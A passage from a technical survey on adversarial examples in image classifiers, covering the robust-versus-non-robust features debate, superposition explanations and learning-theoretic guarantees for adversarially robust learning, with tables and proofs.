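| Ordinary, images built from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images built from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the data thus made ordinarily trained networks somewhat robust, though far less so than adversarial training does. Later tests in the ℓ∞ norm were less favourable. Crawford and colleagues measured 42.2% robust accuracy at ε = 3/255 for a network trained on such a data set, but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. They also found signs that the network had reverted to using fragile patterns. A robust network's features can be combinations of many fragile ones, so a new network trained on a data set made from those features may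 not learn to combine the fragile ones in the same robust way.

### Why attacks transfer, and why accuracy does not bring robustness

On this reading, attacks transfer because different networks learn the same predictive patterns, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed transfer to the networks' shared linearity. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images made with the ResNet-50 and relabelled by the fixed rule. The better an architecture learned from those images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. The same reasoning would explain why attacks transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, since both halves contain the same patterns.

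The result also counts against Tanay and Griffin's proposal that overfitting is the main cause of adversarial examples. An overfitted pattern helps only on the training images, but these patterns helped on new ones. A learner that minimizes ordinary error will therefore tend to use them, even with more data from P. The clustered data of Frei and colleagues contain such a feature, because the harmful direction correlates with the correct label in every cluster. A robust classifier requires a training objective that penalizes fragile features, as adversarial training does. This may reduce accuracy, and a later theorem gives the size of the reduction for a simple distribution.

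A feature that is useful on average can still indicate the wrong class for a particular image. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks on these images.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper in August 2019. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns almost nothing about real images. The attack uses ten extra networks, trained like the target but from different random starting weights, and minimizes

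loss(θ, z, t) + average over i of loss(θ_i, z, y).

The first term makes the target network choose the wrong class t, and the second makes the other ten networks keep the correct label y. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed relabelling on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 2.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the altered images gave clean test images the correct label and the shifted label.

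| Attack | Transfer to a new network | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack still fooled its target about 99% of the time, so a network can have weaknesses that reflect no useful pattern in the data. But the ℓ2 limit is five times the one in the original experiment, so these figures don't show how common such weaknesses are among the smaller changes.

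In a second experiment, a network became fragile after training on data in which Nakkiran saw no fragile patterns. The images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule can tell the two kinds apart even after changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 was still robust after one pass through the data. Once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, it changed its answer on almost every test image when attacked at ε = 0.01.

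Nakkiran also called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, since every distribution has such features. For example, the earlier classifier counts as a useful, non-robust feature because it is correct at 0 and 1, the only inputs in the data, but wrong close to them, although the fault is entirely in the function. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) makes a related point by combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one to get a feature that meets the definition.

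In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that the definition allows Goh's combination but replied that the fixed relabelling excludes it as an explanation. An attack would flip only the useless part, and the new network would learn the wrong label from the useful part. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition can express. They also said they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing the bugs in a network will not make it robust. They saw Nakkiran's result as further support for their account of transfer, because the examples that did not transfer were also the ones from which a network learned nothing.

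The reply by Engstrom and colleagues is weaker where it cites the 43.7% against 16.2% as evidence that networks rely more on the non-robust features than on the visible ones. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment with ordinary PGD, the result was reversed, with 40.4% for the visible features and 23.7% for the non-robust ones.

In another comment, Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was simply copying the old one through its labels, which is called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also worked when the two networks had different architectures, so the second could not be copying the first one's weights. They did not object to the idea that it was copying the first one's features, since those could help on real test images only if they were useful. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can also learn from the high-frequency part of images, which looks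 meaningless to people, and urged researchers to study other kinds of change besides small perturbations.

### How many attacks use useful features?

Crawford and colleagues estimated the mix in 2026. For each successful attack, they compared the average output of four similar networks on the original and altered images. They scaled the difference so that 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the usual difference between real images of the two classes. They call examples near 0 adversarial bugs. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10.

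| ε | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the smallest successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs, but at the standard ε of 8/255 almost none were. However, the measure counts whatever transfers as a feature of the data, so it would wrongly include a fault shared by all networks of one design.

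Sharpness-aware training looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights themselves change slightly. It removed many of the bugs, but the average ℓ∞ change needed to manipulate the useful features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 0.6%. This is good evidence that repairing bugs is not enough to make a network robust.

### Do the features help other learning methods?

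Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a truly useful feature should help under more than one way of learning. They trained three kinds of model without labels on data sets built from robust and from ordinary networks: contrastive learning, which matches different views of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion models. They then trained a linear classifier on what each method had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images. Across these methods and ordinary supervised training, the lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.791 for the robust data and 0.307 for the non-robust data. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between learning methods.

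Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one method of learning. The transfer result supports a narrower version of the 2019 account, in which networks share fragile patterns mainly if they learn in similar ways. The low ratio is weaker evidence. Each image in the non-robust data set visibly shows a randomly chosen picture unrelated to its label, and nothing in training without labels favours the faint pattern that predicts the label over that picture. The pattern can therefore correlate with the label, as the 2019 definition requires, and still be of little use to a method that doesn't use labels.

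### Superposition

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might come from the way networks store information. A layer with n units can represent more than n concepts if it gives each one a direction and lets the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it works well as long as few concepts are active at once. If concept i has direction v_i and activation a_i, the layer's reading for concept j is

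a_j + Σ a_i (v_i·v_j), summed over all i other than j.

The sum is interference. If 50 other concepts each overlap with concept j by 0.1, an attacker who activates each of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading for concept j without activating concept j itself. These small contributions add up as they do in a linear score.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea further on small networks that represent 100 features with only 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they could measure superposition only indirectly, but the measurements again suggested that robust networks have less of it. They could not change the superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed, so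 they cannot tell how much of the fragility superposition causes. They suggest that networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial images because the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this.

That explanation works only if the new network responds to the same combinations as the old one. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show when this can happen. In their artificial task, 5% of attacks transferred between networks when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 98% did when strong correlations led every network to arrange its features in nearly the same way. Here too the data determine which attacks transfer, so the superposition account can complement the one from 2019. When a network had enough dimensions to keep all the classes separate, none of 1,000 attacks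 succeeded.

The evidence from image classifiers is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of a CIFAR-10 network and used the overlaps between its ten class directions to predict how an attack would affect the other classes' scores. When the layer had two dimensions, the predictions correlated at 0.89 with the actual effects, but the network's accuracy on clean images was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary.

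## A learning guarantee against an adversary who corrupts inputs

Accuracy under PGD can't prove that a network is robust, because PGD may miss harmful inputs. But if the adversary can turn each input into only a few others, the learner can check every one. *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015) proves a learning guarantee for this case. In the paper's example, a company decides from employees' records who deserves a bonus, and a manager can round the reported hours up or down.

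In this model, each input x has a set U(x) of at most k corrupted versions, which the learner knows. The training examples are clean. At test time the adversary sees a new x and picks any z in U(x). The learner sees only z and has to predict the label of x. The guarantee is agnostic, meaning it doesn't assume that some hypothesis in the class predicts perfectly against this adversary.

### Choosing before or after seeing the input

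Mansour, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Robust Probabilistic Inference*, studied a weaker adversary, who must choose one of k modification rules before seeing the input. A broken sensor works like such a rule because it distorts every reading in the same way. Another example is the single change that flips the predictions for almost all test examples in the clustered data of Frei and colleagues. FGSM, by contrast, computes a new change for each image.

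An adversary can cause much more error if it sees the input before choosing how to corrupt it. Suppose the input is equally likely to be 0.4, labelled "−", or 0.6, labelled "+", and the adversary can raise or lower it by 0.1. An adversary who sees the input first can turn both into 0.5, where any prediction is wrong half the time. An adversary who must choose "raise" or "lower" before seeing the input can move only one of the two to 0.5. A learner who guesses at random at 0.5 and answers correctly elsewhere has an error of 25%.

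The algorithm of Mansour and colleagues runs in time polynomial in the number of rules. An adversary who chooses after seeing the input can treat every input differently, which is equivalent to having a separate rule for every combination of choices. With 1,000 possible inputs and ten versions of each, there are 10^1000 rules, so this stronger adversary required a different algorithm.

### The game and its value

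Feige and colleagues let the learner use a mixture of hypotheses. The learner gives each h in H a probability Q(h) and draws one hypothesis at random for each prediction. The adversary knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. The learner's loss is

L(Q) = E[ max over z in U(x) of the probability that the drawn h has h(z) ≠ y ].

According to the paper's abstract, the learner outputs a single hypothesis from H, but in the theorem it outputs a mixture, so it is improper. Suppose there is one input, labelled "+", with three corrupted versions z₁, z₂ and z₃, and H has three members, h₁, h₂ and h₃, each wrong only on the version with its own number. Every member has a robust error of 100%, because the adversary can always pick the version that member gets wrong. A learner who draws one of the three members at random is wrong only a third of the time, whichever version the adversary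 picks. No mixture can do better, because an adversary who picks a version at random makes every member wrong a third of the time.

The lowest loss that the learner can guarantee therefore equals the highest loss that the adversary can force. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees this equality in every finite game where one side's loss is the other's gain, as long as both sides may randomize. This loss is called the value of the game, v. It is never higher than the robust error of the best single member of H, and here it is much lower.

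One reason ordinary learning theory does not apply directly is that the adversary adapts to the classifier, so the corrupted inputs have no fixed distribution. If the adversary must first announce a randomized strategy, the inputs do have a fixed distribution, and finding the best hypothesis for it is an ordinary ERM problem. The minimax theorem guarantees that the adversary loses nothing by going first if it announces its best strategy. The remaining task is to find that strategy.

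### Raising the weight of the copies that fool the learner

The algorithm starts by listing the corrupted versions of all n training examples, which gives up to nk copies. Each copy keeps its original's label and gets a weight of 1. Each round then has three steps:

1. Divide each copy's weight by the total weight of all copies of the same example. The result is the copy's share.
2. Run ordinary ERM on all the copies, counting each error in proportion to the copy's share. The result is this round's hypothesis.
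3. Multiply the weight of every copy that this hypothesis gets wrong by 1 + η, where η is a small positive number.

After T rounds the learner outputs the average of all T hypotheses, meaning the mixture that draws each round's hypothesis with equal probability.

The first step keeps the total weight of every example equal. Boosting, a related way of combining classifiers, lets weight concentrate on the hardest examples. That would give the adversary too much power, because the real adversary can choose how to corrupt an example but not which example comes up.

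In the game with three hypotheses, each hypothesis gets one version wrong, and its weighted error is that version's share. With η = 0.5 and ties going to the lowest number, the algorithm runs as follows.

| Round | Share of z₁ | Share of z₂ | Share of z₃ | Hypothesis chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | h₁ |
| 2 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.286 | h₂ |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 | h₃ |
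| 4 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | h₁ |

After three rounds, the average is the optimal mixture. The hypothesis from any single round still has a robust error of 100%.

### Why the average is nearly optimal

The proof follows the total weight of one example's copies. Let F_t be the share of that weight on copies that the hypothesis of round t gets wrong. The total starts at k or less, and round t multiplies it by 1 + ηF_t. Let M be the number of rounds in which the hypothesis was wrong on the copy that fooled it most often. That copy alone ends with a weight of (1 + η)^M, which can't exceed the total:

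(1 + η)^M ≤ k(1 + ηF₁)(1 + ηF₂)…(1 + ηF_T).

Taking logarithms, and using η − η² ≤ ln(1 + η) and ln(1 + ηF) ≤ ηF, gives

(1 − η)M ≤ F₁ + F₂ + … + F_T + (ln k)/η.

This is a regret bound. Over the T rounds, the changing weights caused nearly as much error as the best fixed copy would have caused. Dividing by T, using M ≤ T, and averaging over the n examples gives

average of M/T ≤ average of F_t + η + (ln k)/(ηT).

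The left side is the loss of the output mixture on the training sample when the adversary picks the worst copy of every example. The average of F_t is at most v, here the value of the game on the sample, because ERM found the best hypothesis against each round's shares. With η = α/2 and T = 4·ln k/α², each of the last two terms is at most α/2, so the mixture's loss is at most v + α.

The published theorem requires n times as many rounds:

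T ≥ 4n·ln k/α².

With n = 1,000, k = 10 and α = 0.1, that is about 920,000 rounds, each with an ERM call on 10,000 copies. The factor n is unnecessary. Feige and colleagues sum the losses over the examples instead of averaging them, then bound the sum by T, although it can be as large as nT. Averaging the same regret inequality over the examples shows that about 920 rounds are enough.

### From the sample to fresh inputs

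To extend the guarantee to fresh inputs, the theorem requires a sample of

n ≥ (1/α⁴)·log(|H|/δ),

leaving out constant factors. With 1,000 hypotheses, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 115,000 examples. The 1,000 examples in the last calculation would therefore be too few for this theorem to guarantee anything about new inputs.

Agnostic bounds usually contain 1/α², and the extra factor comes from averaging. There are too many possible averages of a million hypotheses to check each one against the sample. The proof therefore replaces the average with a smaller one, over about 1/α² hypotheses drawn at random from the million, which gives nearly the same answers. There are about |H|^(1/α²) such small averages. The logarithm of that number contributes one factor of 1/α², and the usual sampling error contributes the other. The two averages must also agree on all k versions of an input at once,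 which adds a factor of roughly log k that the printed bound omits but that hardly matters for k = 10.

The guarantee is also weaker than a bound on robust error, because the adversary must choose z without knowing which hypothesis the learner will draw. If the learner draws a new hypothesis for each submission, an attacker can keep sending the same z, and in the example ten attempts produce at least one wrong answer 98% of the time. A fixed majority vote removes the randomness, and in the example it is always right. In general, its robust error is at most twice the mixture's loss, because the vote can be wrong at z only if at least half the hypotheses are wrong there. This bound is useful if v is 2% but not if v is 40%.

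### The size of an image's perturbation set

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, which lets each pixel change by up to 63 whole grey levels in either direction. Each of the 784 pixels can take up to 127 values, so an image has up to 127^784 versions, or about 10^1650. The true number is smaller because no pixel can be darker than black or lighter than white, but it is still far too large to list.

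Feige and colleagues guarantee a running time polynomial in k, but this is no use for images because the first ERM call already needs all the copies of every image. The number of rounds is not the obstacle, since it depends on ln k, which is only about 3,800. For α = 0.1, the averaged bound requires about 1.5 million rounds.

A gradient attack searches for one harmful copy instead of listing them all. In adversarial training, the attack makes the strongest response it can to the current network, and the trainer then changes the network's weights slightly. In the algorithm with the weighted copies, by contrast, the learner finds the best response in every round and the adversary's shares change slowly. Those shares keep a record of which copies fooled earlier hypotheses, which FGSM and PGD don't do. Adversarial training also normally keeps only the final network. In the game with three hypotheses,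 a trainer who always switched to a hypothesis that withstood the last attack would keep returning to earlier hypotheses, and the last one would be as easy to fool as the first.

The theorem therefore doesn't apply to adversarial training, even for a short list of corruptions. It also assumes an exact ERM solver, and minimizing the number of errors exactly is computationally hard even for linear classifiers when none fits the data perfectly.

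### The best possible error when any classifier is allowed

Feige and colleagues also asked how much error corruption makes unavoidable, even for a learner that is not restricted to a class H. In this second setting, which they call inference, the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs and can look up the correct label of any of them. It only has to work out the label of the clean input that was corrupted into z.

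The lowest possible error can be calculated from a graph with one node for each clean input, weighted by that input's probability. An edge joins a positive input to a negative one if the adversary could corrupt both into the same input. The lowest error is the smallest total weight of a vertex cover, which is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge.

Suppose there are two positive inputs, a with probability 0.3 and b with probability 0.2, and two negative inputs, c with probability 0.1 and d with probability 0.4. The confusable pairs are a–c, b–c and b–d. The lowest-weight cover is {b, c}, with a weight of 0.3. The learner accepts possible errors on those two inputs, answers "+" whenever z could have come from a, and answers "−" whenever it could have come from d. These rules never conflict, because a and d share no corrupted version. The learner is always right on a and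 d, so its error is at most 0.3.

The adversary can force the same error by matching positive probability with negative probability. It always turns c into a version shared with a, and turns a into that version one time in three, so each contributes 0.1. It always turns b into a version shared with d, and turns d into that version half the time, so each contributes 0.2. The two labels are equally likely at each shared version, so any prediction causes an error of 0.1 at the first and 0.2 at the second, for a total of 0.3. Neither the learner nor the adversary can improve on this, because in a graph whose edges only join positives to negatives, the maximum weight of a matching always equals the minimum weight of a cover.

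Computing the whole cover takes time polynomial in the number of possible inputs, which is far too long for images. Feige and colleagues therefore present a local algorithm that decides whether to give up an input by examining only its neighbourhood in the graph. If k and the desired accuracy are fixed, its running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. But an input can have up to k² neighbours, and they concede that the constants may be prohibitively large. The learner also needs a perfect source of labels for clean inputs, which no one has for photographs. The cover measures only the error caused by corruption and excludes the error from learning on a limited sample.

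### Infinite classes and sharper bounds

The sample bound contains log|H|, so it gives no guarantee for an infinite class such as all linear classifiers. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, replaced log|H| with the VC dimension d and reduced 1/α⁴ to 1/α². They require a sample of order

(1/α²)·( k·d·log^(3/2 + c)(k·d) + log(1/δ) ),

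where c can be any positive constant. They also extended the algorithm to more than two classes and to predicting numbers. Cutting α from 0.1 to 0.01 now multiplies the required sample by 100 instead of 10,000. The price is the factor k. For a finite class, the older bound can still be the smaller one if each input has thousands of versions and α is not very small.

For a single classifier from H, rather than an average of many, a simple count gives a better result. The robust errors of h on n examples depend only on its labels for the nk copies. A class of VC dimension d can label nk points in at most (enk/d)^d ways, where e = 2.718…, so it can't produce all 2^n patterns of robust errors once n is much larger than d·log k. RERM can therefore learn with a number of examples that grows with log k instead of k. For MNIST, linear classifiers have d = 785 and can produce every pattern on at most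 about 4.3 million images, even though k is about 10^1650, but this limit is still about 70 times the size of the training set.

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, showed that for linear classifiers the true limit is 785, the same as without an adversary. They replaced each classifier h with a corrupted version that answers "+" or "−" at x only if h gives that answer throughout U(x). Otherwise it outputs a special symbol that always counts as wrong. The ordinary error of the corrupted version equals the robust error of h. They then defined the adversarial VC dimension as the largest number of labelled examples on which the corrupted classifiers can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. If this dimension is d′, RERM needs at most

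C·( d′·log(d′/α) + log(1/δ) )/α²

examples, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the class or the adversary. Cullina and colleagues call their sample bounds the first for PAC learning with an adversary at test time, although the 2015 theorem had already given one for finite classes.

For an ℓ∞ limit, the proof that d′ = D + 1 uses the fact behind FGSM on a linear model that the worst change lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁. Rescaling w and b together so that ‖w‖₁ = 1 changes no prediction, and the classifier is then robustly correct on (x, y) exactly when y(w·x + b) > ε. Take n > D + 1 examples and let s_i be the value of y(w·x + b) on example i. The values s₁, …, s_n depend linearly on only D + 1 numbers, the weights and b, so there are fixed numbers u₁, …, u_n, not all zero, such that u₁s₁ + … + u_n s_n = 0 for every linear classifier. Reversing all the signs of the u_i if necessary makes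 their sum zero or positive.

Suppose some classifier were robustly correct on exactly the examples with u_i > 0. Then s_i would be above ε on those examples and at most ε on the rest, so u₁s₁ + … + u_n s_n would be greater than ε(u₁ + … + u_n), which is at least 0. But u₁s₁ + … + u_n s_n is 0, so no classifier produces this pattern. The limit on n doesn't depend on ε or on the number of versions in U(x). The theorem also covers the ℓ2 norm.

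A stronger adversary therefore doesn't increase this bound on the data needed to approach the best linear classifier, but it can make the best one worse. The logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on 3s and 7s had a robust error of 99%. A linear classifier trained robustly on the same digits would presumably do better, but the theorem doesn't give the best one's error. The sample bound is also loose. With C = 1, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it requires about 700,000 examples, more than ten times the MNIST training set. Cullina and colleagues also point out that RERM is still too hard to compute efficiently.

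Other classes can become harder to learn. Suppose the inputs are points with D whole-number coordinates, and each classifier labels one point "+" and all others "−". The VC dimension is 1, because no classifier labels two points "+". Now suppose the adversary can change every coordinate by up to 1, and take D examples labelled "−", where example i has −1 in position i and 1 everywhere else. If a classifier's "+" point consists of zeros and ones, the adversary can move example i to that point, causing an error, exactly when the point has a 0 in position i. All 2^D patterns of errors are therefore possible, so the adversarial dimension is at least D.

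Each input in this class has k = 3^D versions, so D is proportional to log k. The log k in the counting argument therefore cannot be removed in general. If the perturbation sets are unlimited, the adversarial dimension can be infinite even when d is finite. These bounds then give no guarantee for RERM, though a different kind of learner may still succeed. Cullina and colleagues left calculating the adversarial dimension of neural networks to future work.

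## Why adversarial training can fail in theory, and how voting repairs it

In 2019 Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 on which RERM and every other proper learner can fail, however large the training sample. They also proved that an improper learner, which outputs a vote among members of the class, succeeds on every class of finite VC dimension. Their bound on the number of training examples needed could grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Two papers from 2026 reduced it to the number that ordinary learning requires.

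### A class with private errors

Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, have the correct label "+", and their perturbation sets, U(x₁) and U(x₂), do not overlap. The class has four classifiers. Each outputs "+" everywhere except at certain points, and no two classifiers err at the same point. Points a and c₁ lie in U(x₁), and points b and c₂ lie in U(x₂).

| Classifier | At a | At b | At c₁ | At c₂ | Robust error at x₁ | Robust error at x₂ |
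|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | + | + | + | + | no | no |
| h₁₀ | − | + | + | + | yes | no |
| h₀₁ | + | − | + | + | no | yes |
| h₁₁ | + | + | − | − | yes | yes |

The last two columns contain all four patterns, so the robust errors have a VC dimension of at least 2. The class itself has a VC dimension of only 1. To label two points in all four ways, some member would have to label both "−". Only h₁₁ has two private points, c₁ and c₂, and every classifier in the table gives both the same label.

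The construction works for any number of inputs. Twenty inputs require 2²⁰ classifiers, or about a million, one for each pattern of robust errors. If the perturbation sets are balls, they contain more than enough points to give every classifier its own points. The VC dimension is still 1, even though the robust errors take every possible pattern. Ordinary learning is trivial because all the classifiers label the original inputs correctly.

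### Why every proper learner fails

Suppose the learner receives n examples. Montasser and colleagues take 3n inputs and keep only the classifiers that have private errors at exactly n of them. The distribution P is uniform over 2n of the inputs, but the learner does not know which 2n. One classifier has all its errors at the other n inputs, so its robust error is zero and the setting is realizable.

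A proper learner must output a classifier with n errors. RERM places them all at inputs missing from the sample, so its robust error on the training sample is zero. But the sample contains at most n of the 2n inputs in P, so at least half of the missing inputs are in P. On average, at least n/2 of the errors therefore fall on the 2n inputs in P, which gives a robust error of at least 25%.

The smallest case has n = 1, with three inputs and three classifiers, each of which fails at a different input. P produces two of the inputs, each with probability 1/2. After seeing one of them, RERM returns a classifier that fails at one of the other two inputs. Half the time, that input is the other one P produces, and the classifier's robust error is then 50%.

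More data would solve any one of these problems, because the learner would eventually see all 2n inputs. The full class therefore combines infinitely many groups of inputs and classifiers, one for each n. The classifiers in each group output "−" on the original inputs of every other group, so choosing one from the wrong group gives a robust error of 100%. Montasser and colleagues show that the VC dimension of the full class is still at most 1. Yet for every proper learner and every sample size n, there is a distribution on which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

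The failure occurs because PAC learning requires a single number of examples that is enough for every distribution P. For each distribution in the construction, some number is enough, but no single number is enough for all of them. The theorem covers every learning rule that outputs a member of H, so adding a penalty to RERM or replacing its error count with a smooth loss does not help.

Voting fixes this problem. A single training example identifies the right group of classifiers, because the members of all other groups misclassify it. The learner can then take a majority vote of any three different classifiers from that group. At any private point, at most one of the three is wrong, and the other two outvote it. The vote therefore has no robust errors, while a proper learner can still have an expected robust error of 25% after a million examples.

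This class is artificial. A neural network's scores change continuously with the input, so its errors normally fill small regions rather than isolated points. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any class of networks used in practice has such a gap between proper and improper learners. Low robust error on the training sample often fails to carry over to new images, which is called robust overfitting, but this could have other causes.

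### The improper learner of 2019

In general, different classifiers can make the same errors, so a learner needs a way to choose the voters. The method of Montasser and colleagues combines boosting with sample compression, which means describing a classifier by a small part of its training data. It assumes the realizable setting and has four steps:

1. Run RERM on every small subset of the training sample, with a subset size proportional to d. This gives a large but finite pool of classifiers.
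2. List the altered versions of all training inputs. If every classifier in the pool gives two versions the same label as each other, keep only one of them. The list is then finite, even when the perturbation sets are infinite.
3. Run boosting on the list. Each round finds a classifier in the pool with a weighted error below 1/3 and then shifts weight towards the versions that it gets wrong. After enough rounds, a majority vote is right on the whole list, and therefore has no robust errors on the training sample.
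4. Draw a smaller number of voters at random from the full vote, enough to keep the majority right everywhere on the list.

The length of the list and the number of voters depend on the dual VC dimension d*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. It is the largest number of classifiers in H whose answers occur in every possible combination as the input varies. Two crossing lines divide the plane into four regions, one for each combination of their answers. Three lines make at most seven regions, but there are eight combinations, so lines in the plane have d* = 2, while d = 3. For linear classifiers in general, d* is about as large as d, and for networks of threshold units it is at most a power of d. But for some classes it reaches 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when d = 10.

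About d* voters are enough, and RERM produced each from about d examples. The whole vote can therefore be rebuilt from K examples, where K is proportional to d·d*. The other n − K examples then work like a test set. For a fixed choice of the K examples, a vote with a robust error above α makes no robust mistake on the rest with probability at most (1 − α)^(n−K). There are at most n^K choices, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

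robust error ≤ (K·ln n + ln(1/δ))/(n − K).

With n = 60,000, K = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 18.7%. With d = 10 and d* = 2,047, K is at least about 20,000, so the bound exceeds 100%.

The computation is even less realistic, because the learner makes on the order of n^d calls to RERM (about 6 × 10⁴⁷ for d = 10 and n = 60,000) and then stores weights for a list that can have about n^(d·d*) entries. The theorem was important because it applies to every perturbation set. Unlike the bound of Attias and colleagues, its bound does not grow with the number of altered versions of each input.

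### Bagging robust classifiers

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, replaced this procedure with bagging, a much older and simpler one that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains the same method on many resamples of the data and combines the resulting predictors by vote. Each resample, called a bootstrap sample, consists of random draws with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all.

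In Montasser's version, the learner repeats three steps. It picks a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, draws a bootstrap sample of size t from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on it. The output is the majority vote of N such classifiers, with N proportional to d* + log(1/δ). In the realizable setting, with probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's robust error is at most

C·(d + log(1/δ))/n,

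where C is a constant that does not depend on the class, the distribution or the perturbation set. The factor d* no longer affects the number of examples, only the number of RERM calls. These can also run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting has to wait for the one before.

The main obstacle to applying ordinary learning theory is that the attacker chooses z after seeing the classifier. The proof gets around this by considering an attacker who must fix a rule φ before the learner draws the training sample, and who always replaces x with φ(x). Classifying φ(x) correctly is then an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most d. RERM is right at φ(x) for every training input x, because φ(x) lies in U(x), so the ordinary bounds imply that it is rarely wrong at φ(x) for a fresh x.

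An attacker facing a single classifier has no reason to accept this restriction, but one facing a vote over all possible training samples can do no better than follow such a rule. To change the vote at x, the attacker needs a point z where at least half of the RERM classifiers are wrong. The z with the largest share of wrong classifiers depends on P and the RERM procedure but not on any particular sample, so the rule φ can choose it. Therefore, only a fraction of order d/n of fresh inputs have a z that fools half the classifiers. In the class with private errors, a single RERM classifier can fail on a quarter of the inputs, but different classifiers fail at different points, so a majority rarely fail on the same input.

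The learner has only one training sample, so it uses bootstrap samples in place of the missing ones. The remaining steps show that this substitution loses only a constant factor and that a vote among about d* voters approximates the vote over all bootstrap samples.

### How many RERM calls are necessary?

In ordinary learning, a vote among three ERM classifiers is enough for an optimal bound. Montasser proved that no fixed number of RERM calls is enough for robust learning in general. For every d and every number of training examples, there is a class with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which a learner that makes fewer than d* RERM calls can have robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3. For d = 10, even 2,046 calls may be too few.

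In the proof, the learner doesn't know in advance how the classifiers label the inputs and can find out only from the classifiers RERM returns. After fewer than d* calls, there are always two inputs that have opposite correct labels but get the same label from each returned classifier. The adversary presents one of them when the correct label is "+" and the other when it is "−", so any combination of the returned classifiers can only guess.

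This lower bound applies to specially built classes, and to learners that can access them only through RERM. It does not show that linear classifiers or networks require an exponential number of calls. For linear classifiers, Montasser's upper bound on the number of calls is roughly proportional to the number of input coordinates.

### A counting proof with an explicit constant

Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same realizable bound independently, in a paper posted a month later. Their method, binomial bagging, tosses a coin for each training example to decide whether a subsample includes it. In the idealized version, the learner runs RERM on all 2ⁿ subsets of the sample and takes the majority vote. The proof for the realizable setting is short enough to give in full, and it uses probability only in the last step.

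For each example i in the sample, we form the vote from the other n − 1 examples and attack it on example i. Let q be the number of examples on which the attack succeeds. For each of these, we fix one point z_i in U(x_i) where the vote formed without example i is wrong. The claim is that q is at most 60d for every sample.

Half of the 2ⁿ subsets leave out example i, and these are exactly the subsets whose classifiers vote when example i is removed. Since their majority is wrong at z_i, at least half of these classifiers are wrong there, which is at least a quarter of the classifiers from all 2ⁿ subsets. This holds for each of the q examples, so the classifiers are wrong on at least q/4 of the points z_i on average.

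No classifier can be wrong on more than q of these points. If a share g of the classifiers is wrong on at least q/5 of them, the average number of errors is at most gq + (1 − g)q/5. For this to reach q/4, g must be at least 1/16. So at least 2ⁿ/16 subsets produce classifiers with at least q/5 errors.

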